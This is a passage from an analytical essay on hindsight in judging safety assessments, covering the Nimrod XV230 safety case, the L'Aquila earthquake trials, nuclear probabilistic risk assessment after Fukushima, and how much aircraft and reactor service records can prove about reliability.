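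Haddon-Cave set himself a test similar to a court's, although he was not running a trial. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, he criticised only people whose conduct fell "well below" what could reasonably have been expected of them "at the time", given their rank and role. In Italy, the charge was manslaughter through "carelessness, malpractice, and negligence", as *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* translates it.

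### How the Nimrod safety case came about

Nimrod XV230 caught fire on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. An RAF board of inquiry concluded that fuel had probably escaped into a bay in the lower fuselage and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. The Defence Secretary then asked Haddon-Cave to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and, as Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance*, worked in the ministry's own premises with some of its staff, but he still criticised the ministry and its contractors severely.

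Regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the Review's summary of how the Nimrod's safety case was produced. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of fire around the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified.

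According to the Review, BAE implied at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team did not read them carefully, and later rated H73 "tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The work had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrods' base had taken part, and very few knew the safety case existed.

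### Which defects a reader could have seen

*MASSC Issue 3*, the British military aviation regulator's manual on safety cases, lists the document's specific errors. Sorting them by what it would have taken to notice each one shows that few required knowledge of the fire.

| In the safety case | In reality | How to find out before 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of hazards open, 30% unclassified | The same | Read the reports and count |
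| A system in the bay would detect and suppress a fire | The bay had no such system | Look in the bay |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout flight, to feed an extra cooling system | Ask a crew |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition | Inspect the pipe |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The RAF counted 30 such leaks in 1988 | Ask a mechanic or check the records |
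| No mention that fuel from a relief valve could run back into the bay | Earlier refuelling flights had shown that fuel could get back inside this way | Read the incident reports |

A reviewer could have found the first defect in an afternoon without leaving her desk. The leak rate should also have looked suspicious. If it applied to the whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 planes flying continuously. The rate is less absurd if it applied to each coupling separately, though the regulator still considers it far too optimistic.

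Finding the other errors required contact with the planes or the people who flew them. Boeing's team had the same advantage over the FAA's team at Aloha Airlines. None of the six checks depended on knowing that a Nimrod would catch fire.

It would have been harder to tell which of the open hazards would kill someone. But H73 should have been near the top of any list, since it involved fuel, a very hot pipe and no means of putting out a fire. The Review goes further and concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. That is plausible, but it also assumes the ministry would have accepted the finding and paid for the repair in time.

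Some of Haddon-Cave's language relies on knowing the outcome more than his evidence does. In his speeches he calls the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and says that in 2006 "the inevitable happened". Roese and Vohs describe this sense of inevitability. The Nimrods had carried their permanent refuelling equipment since about 1989, so the danger on any one flight must have been small. He also found the same weaknesses in military safety cases generally, and most of the aircraft they covered did not catch fire. A bad safety case was therefore a poor predictor of an accident in any given year. The Nimrod safety case was still inadequate, because it left 40% of its hazards open and so could not justify the claim that the plane was safe.

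He also sided with the ministry on some points. The coroner at the inquest had accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety" and recommended grounding the fleet until it had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave called the accusation unjustified and thought the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP, the British rule that an operator must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". His defence of flying the same type of plane suggests that he did not condemn everything connected with the crash.

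### Why nobody acted

According to the Review, almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as a record of what they thought they already knew, and open hazards as unfinished paperwork. Clifford's shipowner had also reassured himself by pointing to his ship's past safe voyages.

The record was also weaker than they thought. The manufacturers had added the extra cooling system around 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment around 1989, so by 2005 the fleet had only about 16 years of experience with the final design. The RAF had lost Nimrods before, and the regulator's manual mentions three, including one that ditched after a fire that nobody could put out. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review regards this as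 a missed wake-up call.

Each organisation also relied on the others to have done the checking. BAE had authority as the manufacturer, QinetiQ's signature made BAE's work look independently verified, and the project team had put a relatively junior person in charge. Hardly anyone had read the reports, although the three signatures gave the impression that each organisation had reviewed them.

Financial pressure also mattered. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a target of cutting the military logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in about five years. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) quotes a former senior officer who remembered that an ambitious officer used to have to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 had to be on top of his budget.

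Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe had they known then what they knew now, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Not knowing was a complete defence in *Roe* because no hospital in 1947 could have known about the invisible cracks. In 2004, however, the project team could have asked a mechanic and learned that the bay had no fire suppression. Baber was right that the team did not know, but a court judging negligence also considers what a careful person would have found out.

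### The meeting in L'Aquila

An earthquake swarm, a long series of mostly small tremors, had been shaking L'Aquila, in central Italy, since October 2008. On 31 March 2009 members of the Major Risks Commission, a panel that advises the government's Civil Protection Department, met in the town. Their official aim was to give residents complete information about the tremors. According to The Conversation's *Scientists found guilty for L'Aquila earthquake deaths… but why?*, evidence at the later trial suggested that the department instead wanted to calm fears, which had grown with the tremors and with the public pronouncements of a man named Giuliani. When a meeting is called to reassure people, its conclusion is decided in advance, as it is when a safety case is written for a plane that everyone already considers safe.

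Shortly before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, recorded a television interview. Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* quotes him as saying that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the tremors were discharging energy. Most seismologists, including several who later stood trial with him, consider this wrong.

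Accounts of the meeting differ. Physics World cites reports that the panel thought the swarm did not increase the danger of a major earthquake and that no one needed to act. An editorial in Science Chronicle (2016) says the scientists clearly raised the possibility of a major earthquake but never called it certain. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

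### The convictions

The prosecution argued that the panel's reassurances had persuaded 29 people to stay in homes that then collapsed on them. International Business Times quotes Guido Fioravanti, who lost both parents, as saying that they would normally have left the house, but they remembered the panel's reassurance and stayed. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, called the panel's analysis "deficient, unsuitable, inadequate and culpably deceptive". One member, Franco Barberi, had essentially said that a swarm is not a sign that a large earthquake is coming. Picuti pointed out that this contradicted studies by others in the room, yet apparently nobody challenged it.

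In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi sentenced all seven to six years in prison, two more than the prosecution had asked for. In about 950 pages of written reasons, he faulted them for a "complete failure to properly analyse" the threat from the swarm and insisted that he had not convicted them for failing to predict the earthquake. He found their advice "vague, generic and ineffective", according to Research Professional News' *Science not on trial says L'Aquila judge* (2013). He also criticised them for ignoring a 1995 paper that treated a major earthquake at L'Aquila as certain by 2015. The prosecution argued that one of the defendants, the seismologist Enzo Boschi, had made that forecast himself, according to RenewEconomy's *Scientists found guilty for L’Aquila earthquake deaths… but why?*.

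Science in the net's *Convicted for poor science communication* explains that the panel was accused of assuming the earthquake swarm would die away, as swarms usually but not always do. Many people abroad instead heard that Italy had jailed scientists for not predicting an earthquake, and Taipei Times (2012) reported that Italian state television had described the case that way. In The Independent's *Italian scientists jailed for six years after failing to issue warnings*, the Oxford earth scientist John Elliott objected that the scientists should never have been on trial because nobody can predict earthquakes. His objection doesn't answer Billi, because someone who can't predict an event can still describe its probability badly.

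### The same facts, opposite verdicts

Suppose that the chance of a major earthquake at L'Aquila is 1 in 50,000 in an ordinary week and that a swarm makes it 50 times higher, or 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but the problem is realistic. During the swarm, a scientist would be right to say that a large earthquake is improbable, and a prosecutor would be right to say that the danger has risen enormously. The scientist would be wrong to say that the swarm changes nothing. Whether the panel's assessment was sound therefore depends on which of these statements its members made and how listeners understood them, and both are hard to settle from the record of a single meeting.

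The 1995 paper is weaker evidence for the prosecution than it seems. If its forecast was correct and the earthquake was equally likely in every remaining week until the end of 2015, the chance for the first week of April 2009 was about 1 in 350. That is alarming, but it would have been the same without the swarm, so it was a reason to strengthen buildings throughout those years, not specifically to sleep outdoors that week.

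A judge who knows that an earthquake came in 2009 will also find such a forecast more impressive than it looked beforehand. Hedden would point out that a forecast deserves some extra credit for coming true. But to know how much weight the panel should have given the forecast in March, a court would need to know how often similar forecasts for other towns had failed.

In November 2014, three appeal judges found that six of the seven defendants had committed no crime (Mackinnon, 2014, *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*). The judges upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes in November 2015.

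Both courts judged the same statements, which the scientists had made on 31 March. One court found that they had hardly analysed the danger at all, while the other found nothing criminal in what they did. Competent seismologists disagreed about whether a swarm makes a large earthquake more likely, by how much, and how firmly a scientist should say so. Under the *Bolam* test, an English court would have asked whether a responsible group of seismologists could have given the same advice, and the answer was probably yes.

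De Bernardinis, by contrast, had told the public that there was no danger and attributed this to scientists who had not yet met. Science Chronicle describes his message as out of line with their cautious assessment. His claim was already indefensible on 31 March. As with the Nimrod sign-off, where a reviewer could object to the missing work without taking a position on any disputed point of engineering, the mistake would have been just as clear if the outcome had been harmless. The scientists' assessment had no such obvious defect, and judges reached opposite conclusions about it from the same record.

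After the first trial, Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* complained that identical sentences for seven people failed to distinguish their responsibilities. The appeal judges did distinguish them. De Bernardinis's interview could still be criticised even if no earthquake had followed, but convicting him of manslaughter required the court to accept that particular people died because his words kept them at home. The evidence for this came largely from relatives recalling conversations after the earthquake. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people misremember even their own forecasts once they know what happened. The relatives may well have been right, but nobody had written down beforehand what the victims intended to do.

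### National styles of inquiry

The kind of body that investigates also affects what it finds. *Restoring reason* (Jasanoff, 2009) compares how India, Britain and the United States each looked for the causes of a national disaster. Jasanoff uses the term *civic epistemology* for the ways a country's citizens and officials habitually decide which claims to public knowledge to trust.

Jasanoff's British case is BSE, or "mad cow disease". In 1989 a committee led by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised that the risk to people was very small. By 1996 the disease had killed ten people. An inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, criticised the committee's advice on cattle that were infected but not yet visibly ill. The committee had recommended keeping the most dangerous tissue, such as the brain, out of babies' food, but had recommended no precautions for anyone else.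 Phillips accepted that babies might be more vulnerable but thought this could not justify ignoring every other consumer. Jasanoff traces this reasoning to the common law, in which judges ask what a sensible person would have done. Phillips knew that people had died, but anyone who read the recommendation in 1989 could have asked why it did not protect adults.

The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 looked for a failure to process information. It began by blaming a lack of imagination, then listed four standard steps of analysis that counterterrorism staff had neglected. It concluded that staff had not really tried these methods, so the methods themselves had not failed. The judge Richard Posner disagreed. He thought there was too much intelligence for anyone to assemble the few relevant pieces beforehand, and that a society can do very little to prevent a truly novel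 attack. Their dispute resembles the one between Turner and Perrow over missed warnings.

India never reached an agreed account of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. Union Carbide, the American parent company of the plant's owner, blamed sabotage, while many critics blamed the company or global inequality. A $470 million settlement in 1989 ended the main legal dispute without establishing who was right. Twenty years after the leak, Jasanoff found survivors still waiting for someone to take responsibility for it.

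She also notices that Phillips was reluctant to condemn individuals. He wrote that readers hoping for "villains or scapegoats" would be disappointed, and he excused officials who had made mistakes while doing their duty as they saw it. Jasanoff connects this to a British tradition of trusting experienced public servants. That tradition can't be the whole explanation, because nine years later Haddon-Cave, another British lawyer, singled out ten individuals for significant criticism. He was also judging different conduct. He found that people had concealed unfinished work or signed reports they had not read, whereas the officials Phillips judged had weighed poor evidence in good faith.

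Italy is not among Jasanoff's cases, but the L'Aquila criminal trial restricted the possible findings more than any of her inquiries did. Phillips could blame a ministry's culture of secrecy, and the government abolished the ministry. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, a study of the trial documents, concludes that disaster governance in L'Aquila was inadequate as a whole, because officials treated the risk as purely technical and paid little attention to its social side. A commission of inquiry could have reported that, but Billi had to decide whether each of seven people was guilty of manslaughter.

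## Calculated accident rates compared with the accident record

The judges in L'Aquila had a single meeting and a single earthquake to consider. Nuclear power allows a broader check, because engineers have calculated how often reactors should have severe accidents, and several hundred reactors have run for decades. We can compare the predicted number of accidents with the actual number, and hindsight can't alter the predictions because they were written down beforehand. But severe accidents are so rare that a disagreement over one or two of them can change the result.

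### How engineers calculate an accident rate

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts calculate a system's accident rate from the failure rates of its parts. For a nuclear reactor, they first list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. They then work out which safety systems would have to fail before the event damaged the reactor's core, and how likely each system is to fail when needed. A diagram of these combinations is called a *fault tree*. Analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and add the probabilities of different routes to the same accident.

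Suppose a reactor can lose its cooling in two ways. One is a power cut, after which either of two diesel generators can run the cooling pumps, with a steam-driven pump in reserve. The other is a broken pipe, after which an emergency system injects water.

| Route to a melted core | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut (once in 10 years), both generators fail (1 in 100 each), steam pump fails (1 in 10) | 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
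| Broken pipe (once in 1,000 years), emergency injection fails (1 in 1,000) | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Either route | Sum of the two | 1 in 500,000 |

Engineers can't observe a reactor for 500,000 years to measure its accident rate, so they calculate it from failure rates they can measure by counting power cuts and testing generators.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one generator failure in 20 has a cause, such as bad fuel, that also stops the other generator. The chance of losing both is then about 1 in 1,700 instead of 1 in 10,000. A cause that disables everything changes the estimate far more. If a flood comes once in 10,000 years, cuts the power and disables the generators and the steam pump, the chance of a melted core rises from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 9,800 a year. An analyst who left out the flood would underestimate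 the risk by a factor of about 50, even if every other number were right.

Analysts try to include common causes of failure in their calculations. In a 2011 article included in The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012), the physicist M. V. Ramana doubts that they succeed. For the EPR, a reactor by the French company Areva, the calculated rate of core damage after a total loss of outside power was once in 12 million years. Ramana attributes this low rate to an assumption that the other failures would occur more or less at random. The European Environment Agency also warns that such calculations can only rest on assumptions analysts have made beforehand.

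### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, an American government study called WASH-740 examined the consequences of a major reactor accident. By the 1960s, the consequences in such studies looked so severe that they threatened political support for nuclear power. According to *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013), which draws on the work of Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, and others, officials therefore turned from how bad an accident would be to how likely it was. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had overseen the earlier studies, objected that it would be "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from so little data, and the government gave the next study to someone else.

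The engineer Norman Rasmussen directed the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. His team combined failure data for generic reactor parts and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

A congressional review panel criticised the study's data and statistics in 1977 and said the stated margins of error greatly understated the real uncertainty. In 1978 a review group set up by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed about the margins. It added that no fault tree can be mathematically complete, and that people were misusing the results to judge whether reactors were acceptably safe. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

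Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, and the study's figure implied only about a 2% chance of a melted core in that time, so the accident was some evidence that the figure was too low. Yet the accident improved the method's reputation. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, whereas Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, water escaped through a stuck valve while operators misread what was happening. The NRC's inquiry into the accident then recommended much greater use of probabilistic methods.

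The study was therefore more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating their total. An error that makes every route to an accident look ten times safer leaves their order unchanged but makes the total ten times too low. The order is mostly what a plant manager needs when deciding which valve to replace, but a government deciding whether to build reactors near a city needs the total.

The NRC kept using the method in later studies, and the method now influences almost every regulatory decision about reactors. Downer says engineers still discuss its limits among themselves but seldom with the public. In a 2004 guide, the NRC told staff to avoid statements such as "I cannot guarantee" because they contribute to public outrage.

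### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the coast of Japan. A tsunami about 15 metres high followed, but the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had protected the plant against one of only 5.7 metres. Water flooded the electrical equipment and the backup generators, and every means of cooling the cores failed. Fuel melted in three of the six reactors, according to the magazine Inkstick, and hydrogen explosions struck three of the reactor buildings. The hydrogen came from overheated zirconium, a metal meant to protect the fuel.

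The tsunami was the same kind of common cause as the imaginary flood. As Downer points out in *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (2014), geologists had long known that a similar tsunami struck the area in 869, and their data suggested that one came about every thousand years. At that rate, a plant has about a 4% chance of being hit within 40 years. Before the accident, a widely quoted estimate of the chance of a severe accident in an operating reactor was 1 in 100,000 a year. If an assessment of Fukushima had included a tsunami every thousand years that the plant could not survive, its figure could not have been that low.

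Before the 2011 accident, analysts had warned that the plant was vulnerable to earthquakes, after one damaged another TEPCO plant in 2007. Local politicians also say they repeatedly warned the company about tsunamis. These warnings did not depend on hindsight, even if investigators noticed the tsunami of 869 only because they knew what had happened in 2011. The head of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission later criticised TEPCO for denying that it could have anticipated the flood. It may still have been hard to say exactly how high the next wave would be, but a cautious assessor would have treated that uncertainty as a reason to estimate a higher risk.

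Downer also blames poor preparation on confidence in the calculated figures. Workers had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the plant's gauges, and some of their radiation meters could not display readings as high as a catastrophe would produce. Officials who believe a meltdown will practically never happen have little reason to buy better meters.

### Counting the accidents

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for nearly 15,000 reactor-years. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as three accidents gives a rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years. Counting each melted reactor at Fukushima separately gives five accidents, or one per 3,000. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the US Senate that the rate could be as high as one per 1,400 under a broader definition of core damage. Downer cites an estimate by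 Taebi and colleagues of between one per 1,300 and one per 3,600.

It makes sense to count Fukushima as three accidents when estimating how likely a particular reactor is to melt down, but one is better when estimating how often disasters happen. A statistical test should also count it once, because the same tsunami hit all three reactors. That leaves only three independent accidents in the record, so the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 24,000.

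Areva claimed one case of core damage in 1.6 million years for each EPR. The observed rates are several hundred to more than a thousand times higher, but none of the accidents happened in an EPR, so the comparison shows only that past reactors fell far short of what Areva promised for a new one. A fairer comparison is between the accidents and the rates analysts calculated for older reactors. For example, the NRC calculated a rate of about 1 in 10,000 for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a reactor of the same general type as those at Fukushima. The table shows what to expect in 15,000 reactor-years if every reactor had the risk in the left-hand column.

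| Calculated rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Peach Bottom) | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 (widely quoted for operating reactors) | 0.15 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1.6 million (EPR) | 0.009 | 1 in 7 million |

Three accidents would be unsurprising at a rate of 1 in 10,000 but extremely unlikely at 1 in 100,000, so the lower rate was almost certainly too low as an average for the world's reactors. Downer states that reactors have proved orders of magnitude less reliable than assessments indicated. This is true of the lowest calculated rates, but not of all of them.

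The result also depends on which reactor designs are counted together. Chernobyl's reactor had no Western-style containment building and behaved dangerously at low power, so many Western experts leave it out. That leaves two accidents, or about one per 7,500 reactor-years. Someone who also leaves out the old designs at Three Mile Island and Fukushima has no accidents left. But Downer notes in a later paper that if accidents in old reactors aren't evidence about new ones, the old reactors' accident-free years aren't either. By that reasoning, a defender of the EPR who excludes the meltdowns can't still count the 15,000 reactor-years.

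Some evidence suggests that reactors have become safer. In a 2017 statistical study, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette found that accidents costing over $20 million became much less frequent after Chernobyl, falling to about 1 in 330 reactor-years. Most of these accidents did not involve a melted core. They also found that the worst accidents accounted for a very large share of total damage, so risk may not fall as much as the number of accidents does. Ramana's calculation does not account for any improvement. He projects that 1,000 reactors worldwide would have a core-damage accident every 1.4 years if Cochran's highest rate continued, though he admits that experience is too limited for reliable predictions.

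Not all engineers defend the very low calculated accident rates. In the blog post *Is Nuclear Power Safe?*, Collins (2022), who says he spent his working life in the nuclear industry, puts the observed rate of meltdowns above 1 in 10,000, more than a hundred times what designers claim for new reactors. He agrees with Downer that nobody can calculate a probability as low as one in a million, because nobody can list every way a reactor might fail. He guesses that the method works down to about 1 in 10,000. For higher probabilities, he thinks analysts can safely assume that exotic scenarios are much less likely than the ones they have examined.

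### How defenders separated Fukushima from the method

*Disowning Fukushima* examines why people continued to trust calculated accident rates after 2011. Downer found four arguments, often mixed together, in statements by officials, experts and journalists.

One defence of the Fukushima assessment is that it did not really fail. Engineers design a plant to withstand a stated set of conditions, called its *design basis*, and the tsunami exceeded Fukushima's. The American Nuclear Society wrote that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'", given the scale of a disaster that the designers had not considered. Downer accepts this as a defence of engineers who built what they were told to build. But choosing the right design basis is part of assessing the risk, and here somebody chose the wrong one. In terms of the formula from Ord and colleagues, this defence concerns the chance of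 an accident *given that the assumptions hold*, but people who live near the plant need to know the overall chance, which also depends on whether the assumptions are wrong.

Another argument is that Fukushima was unusual, because the reactors were old and the Japanese regulator was too close to the industry. Downer replies that an American company designed the reactors, that 23 American plants used the same design, and that regulators in several countries had approved it and later reviewed it with updated methods. In August 2011, an earthquake also exceeded the design basis of an American plant, North Anna in Virginia. Downer is less convincing about the regulators, because their assessments could share a method and still differ in quality, as the two inspections of Aloha did.

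Defenders also argued that the assessments would have been sound if people had obeyed the rules. TEPCO had concealed cracks in its reactors, and an inquiry for the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made. Downer agrees that misconduct probably contributed. But people break rules in every large organisation, and even the best rules require interpretation in an emergency, so an assessor has to allow for both. This matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. If one plant in 100 is so badly run that its yearly chance of a meltdown is 1 in 1,000, such plants add 1 in 100,000 to the average, which would double the widely quoted figure. Downer compares accidents to crimes, since any one of them may be preventable but that doesn't mean we can prevent them all.

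The last argument is that experts have found the mistakes and corrected them. The European Union re-examined its plants, and the NRC ordered improvements with a deadline at the end of 2016. Downer welcomes the improvements but points out that nobody knows how many mistakes remain. A margin of error doesn't solve this, because analysts set it to cover only the uncertainties they know about. But his reply shows only that the assessments are still imperfect. He admits that experts might eventually make them accurate enough by learning from failures, but asks how many meltdowns we would accept along the way.

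Most of these defences would be more convincing if experts had made them before the accident. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a serious loss of coolant was "practically impossible" in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. After the reactor exploded in 1986, Western officials called it "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". They may have been right that the design was unusually dangerous, but the agency's safety chief had not treated it that way before the accident. Experts who say that some reactors are not comparable to Fukushima could list those reactors now, with the accident rates they expect, so that others can check the predictions later.

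### Why a meltdown does not refute the method

Downer does not claim that Fukushima proves the method wrong. A failed prediction shows that there was an error somewhere, but it might be in the theory, the instrument or some other assumption. If an amateur scientist finds that water boils at 98°C, for example, the error is more likely to be in his thermometer than in the physics books.

A single meltdown might not show that the prediction failed. If every reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident each year, there would still be a 14% chance of at least one accident in 15,000 reactor-years. One meltdown should reduce our confidence in the predicted rate, as the Bayesian calculation for the ferries showed, but three separate accidents are much stronger evidence against it.

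Before rejecting the method behind a wrong figure, we need to know why the figure was wrong. If analysts had underestimated how often large tsunamis come, they could correct one number and recalculate. It would be more serious if they had multiplied the probabilities of events as if they were independent when they were not, because analysts may have made the same mistake throughout the industry. The most serious problem would be scenarios that nobody had thought of, because no correction could be complete. At TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, an earthquake made the ground sink, which pulled down underground cables and opened a hole in a basement wall. Some radioactive material escaped into the sea. A company official said it had been "beyond our imagination". At Fukushima, by contrast, engineers had considered a tsunami but protected the plant only against one smaller than the one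 that came.

Collins argues that Downer holds nuclear power to a special standard, since every bridge or dam that collapses had also been assessed as safe, and engineers respond by improving their methods. His example is the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam in China, which he says killed an estimated 230,000 people. Its designers had reportedly prepared for a 1-in-1,000-year flood, but the dam was hit by a 1-in-2,000-year flood. His argument is a good reply to anyone who would abandon a technology after one failure. It does not support relying on a claim that a risk is one in a million, and Collins does not defend such claims.

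He values the method because engineers can use it to find weak points and work out how many pumps and valves a plant needs. He also warns that calculations can hide judgement. An engineer makes many choices when she selects the inputs, but her senior managers and the independent reviewers may see only the result, and so rely on judgements they never examined. A reviewer who is given "1 in 500,000" should therefore ask for the fault tree and ask why the analyst left out a flood.

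### What a clean record proves

A company whose system has never failed may prefer to cite its record instead of a calculation. If the system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is

e^(−*rn*)

This chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ *n*, the chance of a clean record this long would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3 ÷ *n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the bound is one failure per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be much lower, but no one can tell that from the record alone.

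Regulators often want critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives a figure of 114,000 years, the length of one billion hours. But a system that averages one failure per billion hours has a 37% chance of running that long without failing, so a failure-free run of that length would be weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

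In a 1993 paper, Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing could establish such low failure rates for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a paper that same year. They also gave the rule that if all you know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start.

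Engineers try to get around the limit with backup systems. If each of two systems has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Testers can check the 1 in 10,000 figure, but to check independence they would have to measure how often both systems fail together, which again requires an impossibly long test. Butler and Finelli made this point about software with several independently written versions. Downer gives a simpler example from aviation. Birds fly in flocks, so if one engine takes in a bird, the other is more likely to take one in too.

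Reactors are even further from a statistical proof. If there had never been a nuclear accident, 15,000 reactor-years of operation still could not support a claimed rate below 1 in 5,000 reactor-years. Proving Areva's claim for the EPR would take 4.8 million reactor-years without core damage. If all the world's roughly 440 power reactors in 2011 had been EPRs, that would have taken nearly 11,000 years.

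These calculations also assume that the system and its use stay the same. Downer mentions that the American army's reliability data for its rifles lost much of their value in Vietnam, partly because of the humidity. Reliability data for software also lose much of their value after an update, unless engineers can show that the change does not matter.

### Why airliners are different

On paper, the FAA certifies a new airliner the same way the NRC assesses a reactor. Its engineers test parts, combine the results in a model and conclude that each critical system will fail less than once in a billion flight-hours. Downer thinks this conclusion should be impossible to justify, yet airliners have proved about as safe as the calculations predict. According to research he cites, a person who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash,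 which is a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight.

He explains the paradox by arguing that the FAA relies on the record of earlier planes more than on its tests and models. Its staff look at how earlier designs performed, check that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new plane to be about as safe as the earlier ones. This works for three connected reasons.

- Airliners have accumulated a huge amount of service. Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights between 1976 and 2003.
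- Their designs change slowly. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners, although both promised to save fuel.
- Investigators study failures in detail, and manufacturers apply the lessons. After the Comet crashes of 1954, for example, manufacturers gave up windows with square corners, where fatigue cracks had started.

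Rare aircraft faults appear only after millions of flights, and a lesson about a particular row of rivets is useful only if other planes have similar rivets.

Concorde's designers departed from this pattern. The aircraft flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. For most of that time none crashed, and people took this as evidence of exceptional safety. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, even 50,000 flights without a crash would have supported only the claim that the risk was below about 1 in 17,000 per flight. One crashed near Paris in July 2000. A single crash gives only a rough estimate of the risk, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million flights, but even the lowest risk in that range is higher than 1 in 10 million.

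The nuclear industry lacks most of what makes aviation's assessments trustworthy. There are only a few hundred power reactors, of several very different types, and builders adapt each one to its site. Engineers do learn general lessons from accidents, such as not putting all the backup generators in a basement, but a detailed lesson from one reactor may not apply to the next. There are also too few reactors to show whether their calculated accident rates are right, so nuclear regulators have to rely on the tests and models.

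Downer goes a little too far when he says that service records can confirm even the reliability that the FAA demands, which is one failure in a billion for each system. If some system on the 737 had never failed in 232 million flights, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 1 in 77 million flights. The record shows that the whole aircraft is very safe, but it doesn't prove that each system meets the FAA's figure.

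An earlier airliner's accident record is also useful only to the extent that the new plane resembles the old one. Earlier 737s had flown for decades before the 737 MAX, but none of them had MCAS, so regulators could not learn from their record how often a faulty sensor would activate it or how pilots would respond. Regulators have to judge which differences matter before they can rely on past flights, and they misjudged this for the MAX.

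## How well reviewers can judge an assessment before any outcome is known

Regulators can compare a new airliner with millions of flights by older ones. Most new systems have no such record, so a reviewer has to work from the assessment and the system itself. Researchers have tested how reliable such judgements are by giving several people the same plant or document to assess and comparing their answers.

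### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

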